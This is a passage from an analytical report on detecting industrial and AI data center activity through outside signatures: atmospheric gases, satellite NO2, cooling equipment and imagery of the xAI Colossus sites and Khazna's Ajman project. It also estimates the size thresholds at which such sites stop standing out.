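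A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, using measurements from Gosan and a station on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Emissions from eastern China were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before the rise, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because most of the world is too far from any station.

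The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the campaign group had already gone to China, straight after the 2018 paper, and found widespread illegal use of the gas by foam makers. The atmospheric data revealed the emissions and their rough location, but people had to visit factories to learn who was using the gas.

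| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2013 | Emissions begin to rise |
| 2016 | Montzka discusses the uneven decline at conferences, with air circulation still a possible cause |
| 2018 | Montzka and colleagues report new production; campaigners find illegal use; China begins inspections |
| 2019 | Rigby and colleagues attribute much of the rise to eastern China; emissions fall sharply |
| 2021 | Two papers confirm the fall |

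Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, some 10,000 below their 2014–2017 level. That drop accounts for roughly 60 percent of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Enforcement in China and elsewhere likely caused the decline.

Emissions of two related gases strengthened the case for new CFC-11 production in eastern China. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process also yields some CFC-12. The region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, then dropped one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. This is the expected order if production stopped first and foam makers then used up their stocks.

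The amount of CFC-11 produced is still very uncertain, because most of it stays in the foam for years. Estimates for 2013–2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Chinese inspectors found little production compared with what atmospheric measurements implied. As with the Soviet enrichment plants, outsiders measured one flow fairly well but struggled to convert it into output.

Conditions for detection were unusually good because scientists had measured the gas since the 1970s, it lasts for decades, and lawful production had ended, so any sustained rise was suspicious. Scientists still needed about five years to establish that new production existed and another year to locate it. No treaty bans the gases that chip plants use, so a rise in those would attract much less suspicion.

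### What chip plants release

Chip makers cut patterns into silicon with fluorine-containing gases. They also use nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) to clean the chambers where they deposit thin films. A plasma splits the NF3, and the freed fluorine strips silicon residue off the walls. Unused gas leaves in the exhaust, where abatement equipment can burn it or break it down.

The table gives emissions from China. The CF4 and C2F6 figures come from *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024), which used nine stations inside the country. The NF3 figures, which include Taiwan, come from *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*, and the SF6 figures come from *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations*.

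| Gas | Use in chip plants | Other important sources | Emissions from China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) | Etching | Aluminum smelters | 4,700 in 2012; 8,300 in 2021 |
| Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) | Etching, cleaning | Aluminum smelters | 740 in 2011; 1,320 in 2021 |
| Nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) | Cleaning | Flat screens, solar cells, plants that make NF3 | 930 in 2015; 1,530 in 2021 |
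| Sulfur hexafluoride (SF6) | Etching | High-voltage switchgear | 2,600 in 2011; 5,100 in 2021 |

Measured emissions of fully fluorinated greenhouse gases are far higher than reported emissions. An and colleagues found that China's official reports cover only 34 to 41 percent of its CF4 emissions and 23 to 28 percent of its C2F6 emissions. *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases* (Guo and Fang, 2024) puts measured global emissions of six of these gases in 2020 at the equivalent of 424 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while countries reported 25 million tonnes to the UN climate convention.

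The gap between measured and reported emissions is poor evidence of hidden plants. Many countries don't report these gases, and developing countries' submissions contain no NF3 figures. Companies also estimate emissions from assumed leakage and abatement rates, which can be badly wrong. Japan does report NF3, but its measured emissions are still higher than the official figure. An observer who treated every shortfall as a sign of undeclared production would suspect nearly every country with a chip industry.

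The measurements also have large errors. For South Korea in 2015, Arnold and colleagues estimated NF3 emissions of 600 ± 70 tonnes, while the later NF3 study estimated 380 ± 70. The 220-tonne difference is more than a third of the higher estimate, even though South Korea is close to one of the region's best stations.

### Smelter or chip plant?

According to An and colleagues, aluminum smelters generally release less than 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 for each tonne of CF4, while chip and screen makers release more than 0.4. In northwestern China, the country's largest aluminum-producing region, the ratio is close to 0.1. In the east, which has both smelters and chip and screen plants, it averages 0.28.

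A simple mixing calculation shows what this implies. If smelters released exactly 0.1 and electronics plants exactly 0.4, and *f* were the electronics industry's share of CF4, then

0.1 × (1 − *f*) + 0.4 × *f* = 0.28,

which gives *f* = 0.6. But 0.1 and 0.4 are only limits. With ratios of 0.05 and 0.6, the share would be 0.42. An observer can therefore tell that both industries matter in the east, but could not detect the opening of a single chip plant from a small change in the ratio.

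Arnold and colleagues came closest to picking out an individual plant. Their maps showed NF3 emissions on South Korea's southeast coast, near a factory at Ulsan that makes NF3 for sale to other companies. The strongest emissions of a chip-making gas may therefore not come from a chip plant. For CF4, two areas in the northwest of the country stood out in three successive years, presumably because of the chip industry, but each area was big enough to hold many plants.

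Abatement further weakens the link between emissions and production. If a plant doubles its output and improves its abatement from 90 to 95 percent, its emissions stay the same. A company might do this for ordinary environmental reasons, and one that wanted to hide its activity could abate even more.

A plant would be easier to notice in a country with no chip industry or smelters, though probably only if it were large or poorly controlled. Arnold and colleagues estimated North Korea's CF4 emissions at no more than 100 tonnes in any year. South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers, emitted about 360 tonnes in 2015, so even a sizable industry could emit less than 100 tonnes a year.

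SF6 is the least useful of the four gases for finding chip plants. The SF6 study attributes much of the gas in western China to power generation and transmission, so a rise there is more likely to reflect a growing grid than a new chip plant.

### Nitrogen dioxide from turbines

When fuel burns in air, some of the air's nitrogen and oxygen combine to form nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of them, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs blue light, so satellites can measure it in reflected sunlight. It usually lasts only hours in daytime and stays near its source, so its sources are much easier to locate than those of CFC-11.

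TROPOMI, a European instrument, covers the whole world about once a day, with pixels roughly 5 km across. NASA's TEMPO stays in a fixed position over North America and takes measurements every hour during daylight, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. Neither works at night or through thick cloud.

Both have detected the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power the Colossus 2 data center. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, by Kevin Gauld and colleagues, estimates how much NOx they release. The team rotated TEMPO's images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pattern from before the turbines arrived. They then calculated

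NOx released = extra nitrogen dioxide across the plume × wind speed × 1.38.

The last factor allows for nitric oxide, which TEMPO doesn't measure. When the team tested the method at seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys, its estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78. Correcting for this raised the Southaven average after February 2026 from 489 to 870 kg an hour.

Gauld and colleagues first detected NOx from the site in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg an hour. A permit for 41 permanent turbines there implies about 47 kg an hour, because those turbines must have catalytic equipment that removes most of the NOx. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect that amount. Its detection limit near a city is therefore probably a few hundred kilograms an hour.

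Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, tested whether an observer could have found the site without knowing where to look. They searched TEMPO's maps of the contiguous US for lasting increases between April and July 2026. Southaven ranked first or second in all 52 versions of the search that produced a ranking, and a wildfire ranked first whenever Southaven ranked second. In TROPOMI data, Southaven's increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations in any year since 2020.

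This is good evidence that satellites can discover a very large, poorly controlled power source. But the search used months of images and a two-year baseline, and the signal stayed small while the fleet was below 700 MW. Detection also depended on the lack of emission controls. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines release about 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour without catalytic equipment and about 0.04 kg with it. If 500 MW of uncontrolled turbines is the least TEMPO can detect there, nearly 6 GW of controlled turbines would be needed to produce the same signal.

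### How much do the turbines release?

The two teams disagree about the amount. Qiang and colleagues built an inventory from the list of turbines, each model's emission rate and figures for how much the turbines ran in June 2026. The inventory gives 216 kg an hour for April to July, a quarter of the satellite estimate. Gas deliveries to the site from mid-July to September imply 181 to 309 kg an hour, which is consistent with the inventory.

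Longer running hours cannot explain the difference. After February, the site had on average 934 MW of turbines without catalytic equipment. Even if they had all run continuously, at 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour they would have released about 430 kg an hour, which is below even the uncorrected satellite estimate. So either the turbines release more NOx per megawatt-hour than the inventory assumes, or the satellite method overestimates at this site. The calibration doesn't show which is true, because the seven plants it used are in remote places where the background is easier to subtract. The temporary turbines have no continuous NOx monitors, so nobody can check directly.

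An analyst trying to infer electricity output from nitrogen dioxide would face this fourfold uncertainty even at a site where the turbine models are public. The trend in the signal is more useful, and Qiang and colleagues found that it grew as the company added turbines without catalytic equipment.

Nitrogen dioxide did not rise measurably during construction at Southaven in mid-2025 or at a large data center campus in Louisiana.

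Detection is easier where the air is clean. *Anomalous NO2 emitting ship detection with TROPOMI satellite data and machine learning* (2023) describes how to distinguish the plumes of individual ships at sea. A ship with a 30 MW diesel engine releases roughly 360 kg of NOx an hour, so an isolated desert power plant with similar emissions might also stand out.

### Sites that run on grid power

A data center that buys its electricity burns fuel on site only when it runs its backup generators. Operators usually test these every few weeks, often a few at a time and for less than an hour. Diesel generators typically emit 6 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, so a 3 MW generator at full load releases 18 kg an hour, far too little for TEMPO to detect. Fifty of them running during a blackout would release 900 kg an hour, but a few hours of that would hardly affect a two-week average.

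The power stations that supply the site release more when demand rises, but they also serve everyone else on the grid, so their emissions don't identify a particular customer. A company that wanted to keep its nitrogen dioxide below the detection limit could connect to the grid or fit catalytic equipment, as many already do for cost or legal reasons.

### Krypton-85

Krypton-85 resembles CFC-11 in having few sources besides the activity it reveals. Nuclear fission produces it inside reactor fuel, which traps most of it until a plant chops up and dissolves the fuel to extract plutonium. It is chemically inert, so rain and ordinary filters don't remove it, and its half-life is nearly 11 years. During the Cold War, US analysts used its buildup in the atmosphere to estimate Soviet plutonium production.

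That long life also creates a background that can hide a small program. Producing a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium creates roughly 15 terabecquerels of krypton-85, or about 75 for a 5 kg bomb. France's commercial reprocessing plant at La Hague can release more than 200,000 terabecquerels in a year. An observer would have to detect a small plant's plume nearby, before it mixed with the surrounding air. Uranium enrichment involves no fission, so neither the diffusion plants nor the centrifuges that replaced them would have released any krypton-85.

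### Water in, water out

Water records are most useful when a large site draws on a small town's supply. Utilities meter their customers' actual use but often treat the figures as confidential. In many places, a company that pumps its own water needs a permit, which states the most it may take, not how much it uses.

Estimating a data center's power from its water use requires an assumption about how it is cooled. Suppose a data center takes in 1.3 billion liters a year. Its cooling towers have to drain some of that to stop salts from building up, so perhaps a billion liters evaporate. Evaporative systems are modeled to consume 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, which implies an average IT power between 43 and 300 MW. A site that used the same amount of water but ran its sprays only in hot weather could be far larger. Low water use is therefore not evidence that a data center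 is small, particularly as more of them adopt dry cooling.

Chip plants rinse wafers with very pure water, and a large plant can take in tens of millions of liters a day. A gigawatt of computing with typical evaporative cooling would consume a similar amount, about 29 million liters a day. Most of a data center's cooling water evaporates, whereas a chip plant sends much of its water to a treatment works, so comparing a site's water intake with its discharge can help tell the two apart.

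Wastewater chemistry is better evidence. Chip plants use hydrofluoric acid, so their wastewater contains fluoride, often with ammonia and dissolved metals. Drainage from a cooling tower is mostly concentrated tap water with chemicals to control scale and bacteria. In the US, a plant that discharges into a river needs a federal or state permit that limits particular substances, and its regular test results are generally public. A plant connected to a city sewer deals with the local utility instead, and outsiders may have to request the records.

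These permits can help identify a chip plant but are less useful for measuring its output. Plants remove most of the fluoride before discharge, usually by adding calcium, so a fall in the reported level may mean better treatment rather than lower output. Nothing in a data center's wastewater reveals what its computers are doing.

Vapor above a cooling tower is the only water signature visible from outside the fence. It contributed to the judgment that a building at Huawei's Horinger campus was running. But the same tower can evaporate more water on a hot, dry afternoon without producing a visible plume, so a bigger plume doesn't necessarily mean more computing.

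## What did the signatures show at sites built in a hurry?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data center in Memphis so fast that only about three and a half months passed between the first visible construction and the first running computers. It used an empty factory and ran its chips on gas turbines until enough grid power arrived. A new roof, a large substation and an air permit usually come before a data center opens. In Memphis the roof was already there, and the other two came months after the start. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna started from open ground. Satellite images there showed work more than two years before the planned opening and contradicted one of the company's progress reports.

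### Colossus 1

The factory had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. It stood in an industrial park near other factories and a gas-fired power station, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The public had no reason to connect the road with AI until 5 June, when the city's chamber of commerce announced the project. Mobile gas generators arrived the same month, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects.

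Epoch AI estimates that the first computers at xAI's Colossus were running by 11 August, with 35 MW of IT power, and that the site had 139 MW by 2 September. measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, puts the opening in July and says xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 chips, while Cleanview puts the opening in September. A 122-day installation starting on 24 April would have ended on 24 August, which fits Epoch AI's dates better than a July opening.

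Residents noticed the turbines that summer. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit law firm, asked the county health department for the site's permits on 1 August and learned that there were none. SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* describes what happened next. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April, SELC released aerial photographs that showed 35. The mayor, Paul Young, said days later that only 15 were running. SELC sent up another plane with a thermal camera, and on 24 April its images showed more than 30 turbines running.

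None of xAI's turbines had a permit until 2 July 2025, when the county approved the first one, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's dated record. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but 15 was the number it had applied for. County officials maintained that the turbines did not need a permit, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

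The thermal images could settle the argument with the mayor, at least for the day of the flight, because they showed which turbines were hot. In an ordinary photograph, a turbine on standby looks the same as a working one. The thermal images did not show how much power each turbine was producing, and SELC was preparing a legal case against xAI, but more than 30 hot turbines are hard to reconcile with 15 in use.

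Residents and lawyers had been complaining about the unpermitted turbines since the previous August, although the Federation credits aerial photography with discovering them. The photographs showed how many there were. Even an accurate count can mislead, because the number of turbines can fall while generating capacity rises. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization that SELC represents, reported that xAI had removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones.

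According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), xAI was drawing 150 MW from the grid through a new substation on 1 May 2025, almost nine months after the first computers started. About half of the operating gas turbines were to stay until another substation was ready in the fall.

The Federation of American Scientists used this site to test how much an analyst can identify in a single sharp image, taken on 19 October 2025. The image showed three substations, 12 turbines with round exhaust stacks, rows of backup generators, and two kinds of cooler. The Federation inferred that the third substation could supply about 150 MW, because it was about the same size as one the local utility had labeled 150 MW. The utility's figures match this estimate, but the test was not blind, because the utility had already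 announced in May that xAI wanted another 150 MW.

Cooling equipment was a confusing signal that autumn because xAI was replacing its air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power fell from 340 MW in July to 268 MW in September, then returned to 340 MW in November. Someone with only the September image could have concluded that the site was shrinking.

### What was in the air?

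Counting the turbines was easier than measuring their effect on Memphis's air. In June 2025 the city hired a contractor to test for pollutants including nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde in Boxtown, Whitehaven and downtown. MLK50 (2025), a local news outlet, reports that the city said the tests found "no dangerous levels" but described them as a snapshot. xAI welcomed the results. According to the Memphis Flyer, SELC called them flawed because the city had not measured ozone.

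Ozone matters for health, but it would have been poor evidence against xAI in particular because it forms when sunlight acts on pollutants from many sources, often far downwind of them. The more serious weakness was that the city sampled on only two days, 13 and 16 June. City of Memphis' *Area Air Monitoring Results* (2025) records that the downtown sampler hung under an overhang at City Hall, more than 10 km northeast of Colossus, from 8:43 am to 7:10 pm. The wind came from the south-southwest in the morning and from the west by evening, so the turbines' exhaust may have crossed the sampler only briefly. xAI had also begun removing turbines in May, so the tests could not show what people had breathed in April.

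Community groups then set up their own monitors. From November to March they found pollution above federal standards at several places in South Memphis, sometimes for days in a row, News From The States reports. The federal government's air quality map showed "good" or "moderate" particle levels over several months, according to the Memphis Flyer, and the county health department defended its own monitoring as accurate. Cheap particle sensors can read too high in humid air. Even if the community's readings were right, they would not be enough to identify the source, because fine particles also come from traffic, fires, construction and other factories.

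SELC also cites a study of NASA satellite data that found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. Weather or traffic could cause a change that small. All three sets of measurements are relevant to whether South Memphis has clean air, but none shows how much of the pollution came from Colossus 1.

### Colossus 2

In late February 2025, contractors felled rows of pines beside an empty warehouse on the Tennessee–Mississippi border. The public did not yet know what the warehouse was for, but a gas-fired power plant a few hundred yards away was a clue, according to The Daily Memphian's *Colossus*. The chamber of commerce announced xAI's second data center on 7 March without explaining how it would get power. On 16 July, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi.

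Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that a satellite image from 8 September showed 121 air-cooled chillers at the warehouse, enough for about 200 MW, and gas turbines in Southaven that were not yet fully connected. By 19 October the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI judged that the first computers were running, with 239 MW of IT power. SELC calls the noise complaints that began in November the first public indication that turbines were running there. The equipment had been visible by satellite two months earlier, but only to someone who bought and studied the image.

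xAI's stated plans lagged behind what was on the ground. Pallone (2026), a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, draws on court filings. On 18 August 2025 xAI's consultant told Mississippi regulators that the plan was for 16 turbines. Eleven days later there were 18, and on 6 September the consultant gave the planned total as 17. The number reached at least 27 by early January and 57 by 9 May 2026.

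When the NAACP sued in April 2026, it believed there were 33 turbines. The state then gave the number as 46. Cleanview counted 59 in a satellite image from 13 May, within two of the court figure for 9 May. The satellite count was therefore accurate enough, and the plaintiffs' count was probably low because xAI was adding turbines so quickly.

Epoch AI estimates that IT power grew just as fast, from 239 MW on 13 January 2026 to 490 MW on 6 April and 946 MW on 15 June. The first of the new cooling arrays was almost complete in the January image and working by 6 April, so it gave up to three months' warning of the rise to 490 MW.

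### The legal outcome

The dispute over Colossus 1 ended without a ruling on whether xAI had needed permits. After the NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it would sue, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. SELC appealed the county's decisions, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot.

The case over Southaven is still open. xAI argues that turbines on trailers are "mobile" sources of pollution, which can run for up to a year without a permit. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected that reading in a January 2026 rule. The Justice Department nevertheless joined the case to try to end it, saying the suit threatened AI innovation and national security. In October Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but ruled that it could not dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution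 suit* (2026).

On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan, but has not decided whether xAI broke the law. If her reading stands, companies in Mississippi will have to apply before they run such turbines, and outsiders could learn of the turbines from the applications.

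### Ajman

On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced its Ajman data center, planned to have 20 halls of 5 MW each and to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with eight free images, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2, taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

The first image, from 3 May 2024, showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which were not enough to identify a data center. By 14 October the site had a perimeter and a dark line across the ground. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was a new road. Khazna's claim that it had broken ground was therefore true.

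On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the building's "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and images from 28 May and 10 June showed workers still covering the foundation layer, apparently with concrete. The steel was only nearing completion on 22 August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation acknowledges, but the ordinary meaning does not fit the images.

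The same April statement moved the completion of the first phase to December 2026, 26 months after the announcement. That is much more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Epoch AI also describes Ajman as delayed. In spring 2025, a buyer or a government could have seen from images of foundations and steel that the original date was impossible, without estimating the site's power.

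The Federation used Ajman to derive a sequence for tracking other projects: clearing, hall layout, foundations, steel, roof, cladding, then cooling and substations, and finally commissioning. It also suggested that images of open foundations might show how many rows of racks a hall will hold, but it did not test this.

### How much warning?

The table gives the date of the earliest image or record of each signature at the three sites, so the work itself may have started earlier. For Ajman, the lead is measured against Khazna's revised date.

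| Signature | Colossus 1 (running by 11 August 2024) | Colossus 2 (running by 19 October 2025) | Ajman (due December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing or new road | 24 April 2024, 3.5 months before | 28 February 2025, nearly 8 months before | 14 October 2024, 26 months before |
| Roof | Existing factory | Existing warehouse | 13 November 2025 (in progress), 13 months before |
| On-site turbines | June 2024, about 2 months before | 29 August 2025, 7 weeks before | None reported |
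| Cooling units | No early date published | 8 September 2025, 6 weeks before | None reported by November 2025 |
| Air permit application | January 2025, 5 months after | 14 January 2026, 3 months after | None reported |
| Large new substation | 6 March 2025 (almost connected), 7 months after | None by May 2026 | None reported |
| Heat | 24 April 2025, 8 months after | Early 2026, about 3 months after or more | None reported |
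| Emissions | Late 2024 (weak evidence), a few months after | December 2025, about 2 months after | None reported |

Land clearing was the earliest sign but revealed the least about what would be built. The chillers at Colossus 2 gave a good indication of its size, but only about six weeks before the computers started. That lead time is uncertain because the computers could have started at any time between the September and October images. Heat and nitrogen dioxide come from running equipment, so they could only give advance notice of further growth. A satellite instrument first detected the Southaven turbines' nitrogen dioxide six months before the site reached 946 MW, but *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* did not appear until August 2026.

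Epoch AI normally assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if it still lacks cooling or power. Colossus 1 took only 109 days from the first new road to the first running computers. It reused an existing factory, so it skipped the foundation, steel and roof stages, which took more than a year at Ajman. This also meant that analysts had no roof completion date to count from.

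On-site power shortened the warning time further. If xAI had waited for the 150 MW grid supply, outsiders would have had about a year between the new road and the first computers instead of three and a half months. The true effect may be smaller, since xAI might have pushed harder for a substation without turbines.

Very large sites still take longer to finish. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. The 1-year figure was a forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW in February 2026. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that the site did so between early April and mid-June, 13 to 15 months after clearing began. An observer who recognized the project at the outset therefore had over a year before it reached 1 GW, but less than eight months before its first 110,000 chips were running.

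The turbines that shortened the warning time were also a signature. At Colossus 2, they stood across the state line from the Memphis warehouse, on a site an xAI affiliate had bought three months before the computers started. An analyst watching only the warehouse would have seen the chillers arrive but missed the power plant.

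## At what size do the signatures stop standing out?

The turbines and chillers at Colossus 2 served hundreds of megawatts of computers. Smaller sites need less cooling, and below some size their equipment looks like what a hospital or an office has on its roof. Koopmanschap and Barten put that size at around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, for a site that nobody is trying to hide. They based this estimate on one small test with satellite images. They think an owner who tried to hide a site might be able to conceal one up to ten times larger.

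### From 100 MW to a single rack

The table compares four sizes, assuming 1 kW for each H100. The last column shows how long each would take to repeat the training computation for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an Epoch AI estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

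| Power | H100s | Visible cooling | Ordinary sites with similar cooling or load | Time to repeat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | Dozens of chillers, or a row of large cooling towers | Chip plants, smelters, steelworks, cryptocurrency mines | 6 days |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | A large chiller plant, or a tower or two | Chemical plants, paper mills, large hospitals, cryptocurrency mines | 2 months |
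| 1 MW | 1,000 | A few air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, mid-size offices | 20 months |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units | Shops, small offices, almost any other commercial building | 17 years |

One kilowatt is a low estimate for an H100 when its servers and network switches are included. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW for the chips alone and 150 MW with their servers and switches. At that 1.5 kW per H100, a 10 MW site would hold fewer than 7,000.

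A 100 MW site is about the size of one of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene. It would need its own substation and around 60 air-cooled chillers, given that 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could cool about 200 MW. Few commercial buildings have similar equipment, but heavy industry does. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images may not distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, although the cooling equipment may help. They also think the images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI.

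At 10 MW, the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, a little over a quarter of a soccer field. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a building to have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the US, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a group of towers beside a building this small would be an anomaly.

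A cooling tower is a weaker clue than the percentages suggest. The US has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, almost all in the smaller group, so 3 percent of that group is still well over 100,000 buildings. The survey also leaves out factories, many of which have towers. An observer would have to notice that the tower was too big for the building, and a 10 MW site might not need a group of them. Based on the flow rates in its permit, each tower at Google Omaha can remove about 15 MW of heat, so one would be enough for a 10 MW site, plus perhaps a spare. As more operators adopt dry cooling, fewer sites of this size will have a tower.

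At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these chillers unremarkable because hospitals, hotels and offices have them too. But central chillers serve only 3 percent of US commercial buildings and 19 percent of the floor space, so a building that has them is on average about six times the usual size. As with cooling towers, a chiller on a very small building should therefore attract some attention. But a megawatt of computers could just as easily occupy one floor of an office block, where a chiller would be normal.

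At 0.1 MW, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners that serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings. With current chips, the container is larger than necessary. By the specifications Rahman lists, one standard Nvidia rack has the computing capacity of about 164 H100s.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, which helps somewhat with smaller facilities. But their pictures still show only the outside, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

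### Clymer's test

The 10 MW figure comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the 0.5 MW data centers was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A program that could find half of them would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the result would have been the same if the program's true limit were 4 MW.

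The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites it covers. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a perfect score on 10 sites would mean the program could still miss up to about a quarter of all such sites, while a perfect score on 100 would lower that limit to about 3 percent. They also give no false alarm rate, which anyone searching a whole country would need. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce about 6,000 false alarms among American commercial buildings.

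Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100s, but it doesn't establish the smallest size an observer could find. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in open research.

### Could a large site stay secret?

Epoch AI argues that gigawatt sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment is so large. Construction also involves thousands of people from several organizations. Stargate Abilene, for example, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI therefore rejects the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project. Rahman agrees that the largest data centers use too much power and land to hide.

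Two past cases give this some support. The CIA located the Soviet diffusion plant, which drew about a gigawatt, before the agency had satellites. Qiang and colleagues' search found the Southaven turbines without prior information about their location. But those turbines lacked emission controls, which an owner who wanted secrecy would presumably have installed.

Epoch AI's list is weaker evidence, since Epoch AI found most of its sites through public leads. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the list covered about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip companies had delivered by November 2025, and that many sites under 100 MW might go unseen. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that even the longer December list covers less than half of the world's working capacity. Most of the rest is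 probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has tried to hide. A secret 50 MW site would therefore be one of many that outsiders had not cataloged.

The argument from the workforce also weakens as sites get smaller. If the number of workers were proportional to power, the 1.2 GW planned for Abilene would imply about 250 workers at a 100 MW site and about 25 at a 10 MW site. Money would still be a problem for the owner. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Google Omaha at $9.0 billion for 237 MW. At the same cost per megawatt, a 100 MW site would cost $3.8 billion and a 10 MW site $380 million. A state could hide the smaller sum in its budget much more easily.

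Other researchers put less trust in satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, including security features in chips, sensors attached to them, whistleblower programs and national intelligence work, and mentions satellite images only as one of several less robust supplements. Koopmanschap and Barten rate the images as partly effective at detecting a concealed site of 100,000 H100s and ineffective at 10,000. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites within that range, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They expect about a million chips to remain untraced and use that number, which would need about a gigawatt of power, as a rough ceiling on the size of any hidden cluster.

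A concealed site still needs the same energy and gives off the same heat, so its owner can only try to make these flows look ordinary. An observer who can check both the building and its electricity use has a better chance of detecting it, because a site that looks like a warehouse in a photograph may still use far too much power for one. But the utility has to cooperate, and it may answer to the government that is hiding the site.

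Sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions can help confirm suspicions about a site, including an underground one. The sensors have to be nearby, so they are little use for searching a whole country. Teague and colleagues consider the use of underwater data centers to evade an agreement comparatively unlikely, but not negligible.

Much of this disagreement is about size. Epoch AI's case concerns gigawatts, while Koopmanschap and Barten are most worried about sites of a tenth of a gigawatt or less. How much those smaller sites matter depends on what they could do. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4, one of the leading models of 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2027 would need about 2.5 million. A hidden site with 100,000 could therefore repeat the leading work of 2025, but it would have only 4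 percent of that projected capacity. It seems very unlikely that a secret site could keep up with the largest open ones, but quite plausible that one could operate a few years behind them.

### Better chips

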